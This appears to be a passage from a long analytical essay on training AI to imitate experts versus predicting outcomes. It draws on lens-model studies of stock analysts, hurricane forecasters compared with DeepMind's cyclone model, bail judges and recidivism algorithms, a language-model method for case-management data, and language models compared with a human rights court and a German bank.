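Stock analysts also get fast and accurate feedback, because anyone can look up a share price. In a study that Kaufmann and colleagues include, 38 professional security analysts predicted the returns of 30 securities from financial profiles with 10 cues each. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with the actual returns, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only 30 securities.

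Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate that models of these analysts would have been more accurate by 0.03, which implies an accuracy of about 0.15. The main problem was therefore either that the analysts weighted the cues badly or that the cues contained little information about returns, rather than that the analysts were inconsistent. In a second study, five analysts estimated future returns from 22 cues, and models of them were more accurate by 0.06.

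A meteorologist's knowledge stays useful because the atmosphere doesn't respond to forecasts. In the stock market, if a published ratio reliably predicted which shares would rise, traders would buy those shares until the advantage disappeared, which is a good reason to doubt stock pickers' cues.

Feedback is therefore not enough without valid cues. An AI that copied the analysts' reasoning would have an accuracy of about 0.15, and training it instead to predict outcomes from the same ten cues might not make it much more accurate.

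### Prediction or relabeling

Anyone can call a field valid after its experts do well, or wicked after they do badly. The label helps explain their record only if there is other evidence for it.

Some of the evidence for these accounts is also weaker than it looks. Stewart et al. found that a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of accuracy, but the lens model equation nearly guarantees this because predictability multiplies its main term. The claim that experts learn better weights in more predictable environments could more easily be false, and the mostly laboratory data that Karelaia and Hogarth collected give it little support.

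Broad labels such as "decisions about behavior" don't predict accuracy well either. Kaufmann and colleagues include a study in which 13 executives, managers and salespeople predicted how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with actual sales, compared with 0.12 for the security analysts, though both groups were predicting what people would buy. Even among stock market predictions, business students who estimated a company's stock price reached a correlation of 0.84, while students who predicted price changes reached 0.22. This is probably because a share's price usually stays fairly close to its recent level, so it is much easier to predict than the change in price.

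High accuracy isn't proof of expertise. In another of these studies, 24 psychology students forecast sales and reached 0.98.

To use the accounts for real predictions, a developer would have to measure the environment independently of the experts. One way is to collect past cases with known outcomes, fit a formula to some of them and test it on the rest. Without that test, overfitting could make worthless cues look useful. The developer would also need to record how soon and in what share of cases experts learn the outcome, and whether their own decisions affect it.

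Hurricane forecasters already do something like the first step. The National Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with those of CLIPER5, a simple model that predicts a storm's path from climate records and facts such as its current motion, and contains no information about the current state of the atmosphere. When CLIPER5 does badly, the storms were probably hard to predict. The center defines skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces CLIPER5's error. In 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts were off by an average of 85 nautical miles three days ahead, and CLIPER5 by 294, so the official forecasts had a skill of 71 percent. (A nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometers.)

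Cangialosi and colleagues describe an unpublished study by the center that tested whether the simple model's errors predict the experts' errors. From 1990 to 2009, the model's errors explained 67 percent of the variation in the official forecasts' annual average error at one day ahead, 40 percent at three days, and 23 percent at five days. A measure of task difficulty that doesn't involve the experts can therefore predict their accuracy, though much less well at long range.

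A measurement of this kind gives only a minimum for predictability. A formula may do badly because nobody has recorded the right cues, or because the true pattern is too complicated for it. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the center's Atlantic track errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 percent over the past couple of decades. Hurricanes became more predictable to forecasters because observations and computer models improved, not because the storms themselves became that much more orderly.

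### How an AI weather model works

Until recently, most of the guidance came from *dynamical* models, which use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. AI models instead learn from records of past weather. Google DeepMind published a paper on its cyclone model in *Nature* in August 2026 and released the model for anyone to use.

According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model starts from the current state of the global atmosphere, predicts its state a short time later, and repeats the process from each new prediction to forecast up to 15 days ahead. At the same time, it predicts each cyclone's track, the strength of its winds and how far they extend. Its developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and a database of almost 5,000 historical storms.

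The model produced 50 different forecasts from one starting point in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If a storm has a 1 percent chance of strengthening suddenly, a set of 50 forecasts will often include no examples of it, while a set of 1,000 should include about ten.

The model learned from outcomes, but experts helped produce the record of those outcomes. Dan Brown, the hurricane center's operations chief, points out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, that physics-based models built the baseline from which the AI models learned. Specialists also produce the storm database by reviewing the observations after each storm. At the hurricane center, they produce a "best track", a path they smooth by judgment. Cangialosi and colleagues say it may differ by 5 to 10 miles from where a storm's eye actually was at a given hour.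 That hardly matters for a forecast several days ahead, but it is a large fraction of the average 12-hour error of about 20 nautical miles.

### DeepMind against the official forecast

DeepMind first tested the model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. DeepMind estimates that meteorologists normally take about a decade to improve this much.

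The 2025 season was a harder test because the storms hadn't happened yet, and because the other side included the hurricane center's specialists. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the two on identical sets of forecasts. These are the average track errors, in nautical miles:

| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
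| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model was more accurate in eight of the ten comparisons. In the Atlantic, its advantage at shorter range had disappeared by day five, while in the Pacific its advantage grew at longer range. The five-day averages come from only 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storms, so both patterns may be due to chance.

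The specialists did better on intensity. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were more accurate than DeepMind's at every range. In the Atlantic, the official error was 6.1 knots in the first 12 hours, compared with 7.1 for DeepMind, and the two were about equal after that.

Results for the first part of the 2026 season are more one-sided. In WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports figures calculated by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center. Through September 6, DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate than the official ones at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their biases.

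The 30 percent figure combines the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October, while the Pacific had a record number, so Pacific storms probably dominate the average. The model's long-range forecasts had already done best in the Pacific in 2025, and its lead in the Atlantic may be smaller.

Three of the hurricane center's report writers, including Franklin and Cangialosi, also coauthored DeepMind's *Nature* paper, so they were not entirely independent of the model they scored. But their scores are simple distances between forecast and recorded positions, which leaves little room for favoritism.

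DeepMind's model had its best-known success of the season with Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first pointed toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. A single storm is weak evidence, and the experts have had successes too. Before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in 2025, the official forecast placed its track within 11 nautical miles four days ahead. NOAA, the hurricane center's parent agency, describes DeepMind's forecasts for Melissa as comparable to the official ones or slightly better.

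### What the specialists still add

The hurricane center's official track forecasts were less accurate than AI forecasts in 2025, even though its specialists could see the AI forecasts while they wrote their own. The specialists had some reason to be cautious that year, because the models were new. In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of its combined forecasts, but the official track forecasts were still less accurate than the AI forecasts.

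One reason is that the specialists want forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. A computer model may move a storm's predicted landfall back and forth every six hours, but officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations. Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its predicted track shifted erratically. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

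The specialists may also be giving the AI model too little weight, as Goldberg's experts did with the MMPI rule. A deliberate preference for steady forecasts could produce the same average errors. To check, a developer could average DeepMind's last few forecasts for each storm. If the result were as steady as the official forecast and more accurate, the preference for steadiness would not explain the gap.

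Another reason Brown gives for keeping the specialists is that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure. This fits the 2025 intensity results, where the specialists were ahead at 12 hours in both oceans. In the lens model, knowledge of this kind would raise C. This human advantage may last, or it may end once someone gives the data to a model.

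Training on outcomes doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Lowry describes an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that showed great promise for hurricane tracks in 2025 but was worse than a simple climate average for intensity. DeepMind had trained its model on storm records as well as global weather, which may explain some of the difference between the two models. ECMWF has since trained a second system to predict and correct the first one's intensity errors. Its paper *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the combination performed about as well as leading systems on 2025 storms that were not in its training data.

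### Copying a good expert

Hurricane specialists are about as good a group of experts for an AI to imitate as any field offers. In the 2025 Atlantic comparison, an AI that perfectly copied their three-day track forecasts would have had 72 percent less error than the simple model, while DeepMind's model had 77 percent less. At five days in the eastern Pacific, the figures were 72 and 78 percent. Copying the experts would have achieved most of this improvement, and without records of past storms, it might have been the only option.

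Requiring an AI to reason from a storm's fine structure, as specialists do, might have led a developer to reject DeepMind's model before testing it on a hurricane. Specialists had long believed that accurate intensity forecasts need very fine detail, because a storm's strength depends on processes close to its core. DeepMind's model uses data on a grid of squares 28 kilometers wide, which the company describes as 100 times coarser than the data traditional models use. A smaller version with squares 111 kilometers wide also performs well. This surprised scientists, and Google DeepMind says that nobody yet fully understands how the models predict so accurately from such coarse data.

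## Bail, parole and diversion: rare events and missing outcomes

Judges and parole boards learn much less from their predictions than hurricane specialists, who find out where every storm went, whatever they forecast. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the judge never learns whether that person would have appeared. Many of the events that judges and parole boards try to prevent are also rare, and an expert who weighs the evidence well can still predict rare events badly.

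### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose a parole board is considering 1,000 prisoners, 100 of whom would commit a violent crime if released. The board has a test that is positive for 80 percent of the people who would commit such a crime and negative for 80 percent of those who wouldn't. The test flags 80 of the 100 dangerous prisoners, but it also flags 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 prisoners it flags, or 31 percent, would commit a violent crime.

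A board that followed the test would judge 800 prisoners correctly, or 80 percent, while a board that predicted that nobody would be violent would judge 900 correctly, or 90 percent. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that psychologists should consider a test efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone. The test in this example does so only where the base rate is between 20 and 80 percent.

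The test is still informative, because the risk is 31 percent among the prisoners it flags and less than 3 percent among the rest. Whether to act on a 31 percent risk depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the board followed the test, it would keep 80 dangerous people and 180 harmless ones in prison, or 2.25 harmless people for each dangerous one. A board that considers one violent release worse than three needless detentions should follow the test, even though its accuracy would fall from 90 to 80 percent. Raw accuracy is a poor measure for rare events because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

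An expert can therefore weigh every cue perfectly and still predict an event too often or too rarely. For example, a probation officer might have worked for years where 48 percent of people are rearrested, and now have to predict violent crimes, which only 11 percent commit. A set of facts that doubles the odds implies a probability of 65 percent in the old job and 20 percent in the new one. If the officer still starts from 48 percent, he will predict violence from people who are four times as likely not to commit a violent crime as to commit one. Matching (G) would not reveal this kind of bias.

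An AI that copied this officer's yes-or-no verdicts would also copy the mistake. If it learned only how much weight he gives each cue, its developer could use the local base rate to correct the starting point.

### Online volunteers against court software

US courts have used a program called COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders' risk of committing another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared it with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and adult and juvenile records. On average, the participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend about 62 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent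 for COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid also found that a weighted sum of two cues did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. The two cues were age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). When so few cues contain most of the available information, even an amateur's weights can do nearly as well as the best ones.

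Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions left out everything except a few strong cues, the participants found out after each answer whether it was right, and close to half of the defendants had reoffended. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, and randomly chose who would get feedback. They also fitted a regression to the outcomes of other defendants. For the Florida cases, the shares of correct predictions were:

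| What people predicted | Base rate | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Regression | Always predicting "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

People almost matched COMPAS when the base rate was 48 percent, as in the original study. When it was 11 percent, people without feedback did far worse than if they had always predicted "no", even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. They were wrong in 40 percent of cases. Only 11 percent of cases involved a violent crime, so in at least 29 percent they predicted one that didn't happen.

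Feedback corrected much of this because people changed their threshold and predicted arrests less often. Lin and colleagues did not test whether feedback also helped people rank defendants by risk, since people's use of the probability scale kept shifting as they learned. In the lens-model experiments, feedback about outcomes did little to improve how people weighted the cues. A judge who received regular reports on released defendants might therefore overestimate risk less without getting better at telling dangerous defendants from safe ones.

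COMPAS and the regression did no better than always predicting "no" on violent crime, so accuracy can't show whether they were useful. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well people and formulas ranked the cases. In one set, from a southwestern state, 9 percent of the people on probation returned to prison. Of those who did, 58 percent were in the half that participants without feedback rated as riskier, only slightly better than chance. The figure was 74 percent for the LSI-R, a standard questionnaire, and 80 percent for the regression.

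Those participants had read longer descriptions, with ten additional cues such as employment and drug use. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to longer or shorter descriptions, which the reviews of clinicians and interviews could not do. The additional cues improved the regression's ranking but made little difference to people's. They didn't make people noticeably worse, perhaps because every cue was relevant to the risk, whereas a real interview or court hearing also contains irrelevant details.

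### New York's judges

The people in these experiments were not judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines real judges' bail decisions in New York City. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The records covered 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74 percent of them, and 15 percent of those released missed a court date.

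The researchers trained an algorithm on this outcome, using each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The algorithm used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. It added up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before, so it could find combinations of cues that a weighted sum would miss. The researchers tested it on defendants they had left out of the training data.

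Judges released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released missed a court date. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and still been very reluctant to jail people who had not been convicted.

To distinguish these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with stricter ones. Court schedules largely determine which judge hears a case, so different judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If judges jailed people in order of risk, the additional people jailed by the second group would all have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third of them did.

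The second group's additional detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Jailing the same number of people in order of the algorithm's predictions would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1 percent. Reluctance to jail people can't explain this difference, because both methods jail the same number.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The comparison with lenient judges avoids a problem that affects most attempts to test an algorithm against a judge. As *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, the decision-makers' own choices determine which outcomes appear in the data. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. The comparison works because the algorithm chooses whom to jail only from among defendants whom lenient judges released, and their behavior is on record.

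An algorithm that replaced judges would also release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows whether those people would have missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned each jailed defendant the rate of missed court dates among similar defendants whom judges had released. By these estimates, releasing people starting with those at lowest predicted risk would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by 41.9 percent without more missed court dates.

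These estimates could be too optimistic if judges use information that isn't in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos. Suppose 100 of 400 young defendants have such a tattoo, and a judge jails all 100. The judge releases the other 300, and 30 of them miss a court date. An algorithm without data on tattoos would estimate that young defendants have a 10 percent risk of missing court. If 60 of the tattooed defendants would also have missed court, the true risk for the whole group is 22.5 percent, and releasing all of them would lead to far more missed court dates than the algorithm predicted.

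The researchers therefore tested a worst case, in which every defendant whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court if released. The algorithm would still have reduced missed court dates by roughly 14 percent or jailing by roughly 19 percent, which are 58 and 44 percent of the original estimates. Much of the benefit came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore known.

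This solution requires comparable judges who differ in leniency, and it fails for kinds of defendants whom no judge releases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some people are not eligible for bail, so there are no similar released defendants from whom to estimate their risk. The paper suggests that when experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case, developers could use that decision in place of the missing outcome. The algorithm would then be trained on outcomes for some cases and expert decisions for others. This helps if the experts agree because they know something about the cases, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the algorithm is trained to treat that prejudice as fact.

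Statistical methods for handling missing outcomes have improved since, but they can't recover outcomes that never happened. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new tools, which their developers tested on criminal justice data. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

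Money also affects which outcomes are missing. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a judge often sets an amount of bail that the defendant must pay to go free. Outcomes are then missing for defendants who can't pay, a reason that may have little to do with their risk. Parole boards also lack outcomes for some cases, as do banks, which see repayments only on the loans they granted.

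### What the judges got wrong

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm on a verdict target, the judges' decisions to release or jail defendants. This produced a model of the judge built from decision trees instead of a weighted sum. The model did better than the judges, even though they could see a defendant's clothes and manner, which the records leave out.

The second-most-lenient judges jailed an additional 6.6 percent of defendants to reduce missed court dates by 9.9 percent. Following the model of the judges would have achieved the same reduction by jailing an additional 4.7 percent, and following the algorithm trained on outcomes would have done so by jailing 2.8 percent. By this measure, the model closed half of the gap between the judges and the outcome-trained algorithm, compared with about a sixth for Goldberg's psychologists. Averaging many judges' decisions could explain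 part of the improvement, but models of individual judges also outperformed the actual decisions. What the judges noticed in the courtroom seems to have made them less accurate overall.

The other half of the gap remains even when judges' policies are applied consistently, so it must come from how judges use the recorded facts. Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, attributes much of the judges' disadvantage to giving the current charge too much weight. A judge with this bias would be too lenient with someone charged with shoplifting who has often missed court, and too strict with someone facing a serious charge who has always appeared. An AI that copied the judges' weights would make the same errors.

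These results describe judges as a group. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Many judges may still weigh the recorded facts reasonably well, but a developer who wanted to copy a judge would need to find out which ones do.

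Judges might also have goals that the algorithm ignores, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities. When Kleinberg and colleagues simulated releasing people by their risk of missing court, arrests for violent crimes also fell, by 15 percent. The researchers could also keep the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail from rising, with almost no loss of the other benefits. These simulations assume that judges would follow the algorithm, but in practice judges often overrule such tools.

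*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of bail judges performed worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. These overrides are deliberate exceptions, like the one in Meehl's broken-leg example. The finding supports Grove and Meehl's advice to set a high threshold for exceptions, though a minority of judges did not do worse than the algorithm.

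### Arrests and crimes

A missed court date appears in the court's own records. Crimes are harder to count, because the police don't learn about all of them and don't arrest everyone responsible. An algorithm described as predicting reoffending usually predicts rearrest, which also depends on where the police look.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that a cue that improves an algorithm's predictions of arrest, such as a person's neighborhood, can worsen its predictions of crime. Imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. It takes fewer crimes to build up the same record there, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighborhoods differ little in how much crime people commit, that person is also likely to commit fewer crimes in the future,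 yet is more likely to be arrested again.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a cue goes with more arrests but fewer crimes among people who are alike on the algorithm's other cues. If the algorithm's predictions are linear in that cue, leaving it out will improve predictions of crime. But a developer can check only the link with arrests, because nobody has a full record of crimes. For the same reason, they had to simulate the crimes when they tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests.

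A developer can use convictions instead, as *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* does. A conviction requires much stronger evidence than an arrest, so fewer innocent people count as reoffenders, but more crimes go uncounted. Any errors in the record of outcomes become errors in the target, so a developer who scores an algorithm against arrests won't notice if its predictions partly reflect where the police patrol.

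### A case manager's inferences

Outcome records may also contain too few useful cues. Diversion programs offer treatment and other services instead of jail to people who have committed minor offenses. They record basic facts such as education, housing and criminal history. An experienced case manager can infer more from these facts, for example that a client who is single, uses drugs and has no steady job may need several kinds of support.

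In *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models*, Li, Shi and Ward (2024) tried to have a language model make such inferences, using a method they call FLAME. They started with 40 written rationales, each a short chain of reasoning from a client's recorded facts to a conclusion. Chicago Booth Review's *Can a Machine-Learning Model Reason Like an Expert?* (2025) describes the rationales as examples of an experienced case manager's deductions, but the paper says the researchers formulated them from expert input and other sources.

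A language model then used the 40 rationales as patterns to write 3,000 more about other clients. Li and colleagues used these to further train two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The rationales are a process target in the form of written steps. The trained model reads a new client's file and infers unrecorded facts, which an ordinary classifier can then use as additional cues.

The first test used data from a statewide program in Illinois, where the model had to infer whether a client's risk level was moderate, high or very high. Chicago Booth Review's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* reports that the model was about 75 percent accurate, compared with 45 to 60 percent for standard methods. The paper also reports an F1 score for each level, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. The parole board's test was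 80 percent accurate but would have an F1 score of only 44 percent.

| Method | Moderate risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51% | 65% | 20% |
| Neural network | 54% | 55% | 11% |
| Random forest | 44% | 69% | 18% |
| Boosted trees | 46% | 66% | 18% |
| FLAME with Llama 2 | 57% | 70% | 38% |
| FLAME with GPT-3.5 | 69% | 81% | 81% |

FLAME's advantage was greatest for the very high risk level, which had only 371 training examples. But the test measured accuracy against the risk level the program assigned, not whether the client later committed a crime. Li and colleagues based the rationales partly on a code book that explained how the program calculated risk, while the standard methods had to work out the calculation from examples. So the test shows that a language model can learn to apply a scoring rule, but not that it can predict what people will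 do.

It is also unclear how much the written reasoning helped. A language model given no examples was right 55 percent of the time, and further training raised this to 75 percent. But the 3,000 rationales were written to fit the clients' actual risk scores, so the model could have learned from the scores alone. Li and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the same scores without the reasoning.

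The second test had a real outcome: whether clients completed the program, committed new crimes, or left for other reasons. The language model inferred which kinds of support each client needed, and the researchers used these inferences as inputs to standard classifiers. They measured the results with F1 and AUC. For a yes-or-no outcome, AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

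| Classifier | AUC without inferred needs | AUC with them | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70% | 85% | 70% | 75% |
| Neural network | 81% | 88% | 70% | 73% |
| Boosted trees | 84% | 92% | 71% | 77% |

A third test used hospital records to predict whether patients would go home, go elsewhere or die. Adding an inferred measure of social support raised the accuracy of four standard classifiers from 63–65 percent to 71–76 percent.

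In the last two tests, the classifiers learned their cue weights from outcomes, so the gains can't have come from copying an expert's weights. FLAME used expert reasoning only to produce cues, much as Einhorn's formula used the pathologists' ratings but not their conclusions.

But if the model derives an inferred cue entirely from facts already in the file, the cue adds no new information about the client. Some of the inferred needs nearly repeat those facts. For example, the program recommends education for clients without a high school diploma and substance abuse treatment for those with drug offenses. Such cues can still help a classifier that has little data by combining scattered facts into a form that is easier to use.

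Outside data could also explain part of the gain. For the Illinois clients, Li and colleagues gave the language model public information about income and other conditions in each zip code, and found its inferences much less useful without it. They had to supply this information because GPT-4 sometimes invented it. For example, GPT-4 gave the median household income in Cicero, Indiana, as $200,000, when the census figure was $72,280. But they don't report giving the same zip code data directly to the standard classifiers, which might have improved as much without any expert reasoning.

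If the program learns of new crimes mainly through arrests, a client's zip code may help predict policing as well as behavior. The program also has outcomes only for the people it admitted, so the results may not apply to those it turned away.

A developer could distinguish between these explanations by giving the standard classifiers the zip code data, and by having a language model infer clients' needs without seeing the 40 rationales. The developer could also ask case managers what each client needs and compare their answers with the model's. The program's data didn't record clients' needs, so Li and colleagues could test whether the inferences were useful but not whether a case manager would have made them.

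## A human rights court and a German bank: language models compared with past decisions

Weller and Barkett used records of many cases from the European Court of Human Rights and a German bank to test whether language models reason as experts do. Models that weighed the facts as the court did were also more accurate, but this link was unreliable for the bank. Weller and Barkett think this is because the court's norms are stable and the bank's are contested. A simpler explanation is that the bank's records show which customers repaid their loans, not how the bank made its decisions.

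### Comparing two sets of weights

Weller and Barkett use a version of the lens model for yes-or-no decisions. A logistic regression adds up the cues like an ordinary regression, but turns the sum into a probability:

log odds of "yes" = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

Each C is a cue, and each β after the first is the matching cue's weight. The intercept, β₀, sets how likely a "yes" is before any cue is counted. Weller and Barkett use *ridge* regression, which penalizes large weights so that a cue found in only a few cases doesn't get an extreme weight by chance.

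After fitting one regression to the organization's record and one to a language model's decisions, they calculate the cosine between the two lists of weights:

cosine = (β_org · β_LLM) / (‖β_org‖ ‖β_LLM‖)

The top line multiplies the two weights for each cue and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so only their direction matters. Suppose a court gives long delays a weight of 3 and lack of a lawyer a weight of 1, while a language model gives them 1 and 3. The products add up to 6 and each list has a length of √10, so the cosine is 6/10, or 0.6. A cosine of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions, 0 means they have no similarity, and −1 means they are exactly opposed.

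Each language model decided the cases under three conditions. In the first, it received only a structured summary of each case. In the second, the prompt also described the organization's weights, with each cue labeled a strong, moderate or weak indicator. In the third, the model received a description of how its earlier weights had differed from the organization's and a request to correct itself.

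### The court

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. Weller and Barkett took 1,000 Article 6 decisions, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. A regression on these cues predicted the court's rulings with an AUC of 0.714, so the cues contain a fair amount of information about the rulings but leave out a lot.

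Ten language models then judged the cases. Without guidance, their cosines with the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Six models were above 0.59 and four were near zero or below. Neither a model's price nor its results on general benchmarks predicted its cosine.

Describing the court's weights in the prompt made eight of the ten models weigh the cues more like the court. GPT-5.4-nano went from −0.21 to about 0.7, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.6. Models that already weighed the cues like the court had little room to improve. Asking models to correct themselves was riskier. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly more than the description did, but Grok 4.1 Fast, which had started at 0.84, fell by 0.35.

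Across the 30 combinations of model and condition, the cosine had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. Some correlation was to be expected, so this is not strong evidence that an AI becomes more accurate by reasoning like an expert. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the court's rulings, and the court's weights come from a regression on those same rulings. Because the criterion is the expert's own verdict, matching (G) is 1 by construction, and a model with weights closer to the court's will tend to agree with the court more often. The models also saw only a structured summary, so they had few other ways to reach the court's conclusions.

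The study therefore can't show whether the court's reasoning leads to correct rulings, or whether there is a better way to weigh the same facts. But it shows that a short description of how an organization weighs the facts can change some language models' decisions. This is useful to an organization with good reasons to want its own policy followed.

The correlation is also less certain than it would be with 30 independent points, because each of the ten models contributes three points and all the points involve the same cases. With 30 independent points, the plausible range for the true correlation would be about 0.71 to 0.93, but with ten it would be 0.47 to 0.96. A positive link would still be very likely, but its strength would be much less clear.

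GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest cosine, also coded the cues. If it applied a particular standard for what counts as an unreasonable delay, it may have interpreted the summaries more easily than other models did. Any advantage was probably small, since Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 had cosines of 0.84 and 0.82.

### The bank

For the second study, Weller and Barkett used the German credit data, a popular machine learning test set. It describes 1,000 borrowers with 20 cues, such as loan size, savings and time in the current job, and classes 700 as good risks and 300 as bad. Five of the ten language models judged all 1,000. Weller and Barkett then scored them on 600 cases, half good and half bad, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

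The language models were right in 44 to 54 percent of cases, compared with 71.5 percent for a regression on the same cues. The cosine similarity between their weights and the regression's ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, so the models' weights had almost nothing in common with the regression's.

In a version of the paper dated May 26, 2026, the correlation between cosine and accuracy was only 0.15, with cosines ranging from −0.23 to 0.50. Weller and Barkett still give the 0.15 figure in their abstract for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. In the current version the correlation is 0.77, though it falls to 0.36 without one of the models. Among the five results without guidance, it is about 0.95. The range of accuracies is the same in both versions, so the correlation probably changed because Weller and Barkett estimated the weights differently, not because the language models made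 new decisions. They warn that choosing different cues could change the measured policy.

The current figures fit the lens model well. A judge whose weights are unrelated to those that predict repayment should perform at about chance, and these language models did. In the May version, regressions reproduced the language models' own decisions with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.96, so each model was applying a fairly stable policy that didn't predict repayment, and inconsistency was not the main problem.

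In the May version's estimates, stating the regression's weights in the prompt moved two models toward the regression and three away from it. Claude Haiku's cosine fell by 0.61 and Grok's rose by 0.41. These numbers may be unreliable, given how much the other cosines changed, but the current version also describes steering as unreliable for the bank.

### Stable and contested norms

Weller and Barkett attribute the contrast to the kind of standard each institution applies. The court follows legal doctrine that it has developed and published over decades, so a language model can learn it from training data and a prompt can reinforce it. The bank's policy, in their view, mixes real signs of risk with social judgments of its time, some of which anti-discrimination law has since rejected. Language models might not follow such a policy, and a model that copied it perfectly might discriminate.

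They also say that an organization with contested norms but a strong link between alignment and accuracy would count against this explanation, as would one with stable norms and no link. They suggest testing clinical guidelines, hiring rubrics and audit standards, and acknowledge that two organizations can't establish a general pattern. By their own test, the bank's correlation of 0.77 already counts somewhat against the explanation, though with only five models it could easily be too high or too low.

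Noise doesn't explain the contrast either. Less informative cues would make every judge do worse at the bank, but the loans are more predictable than the court cases. A regression on the cues has an AUC of 0.776 for the bank and 0.714 for the court.

### Repayment is not the bank's decision

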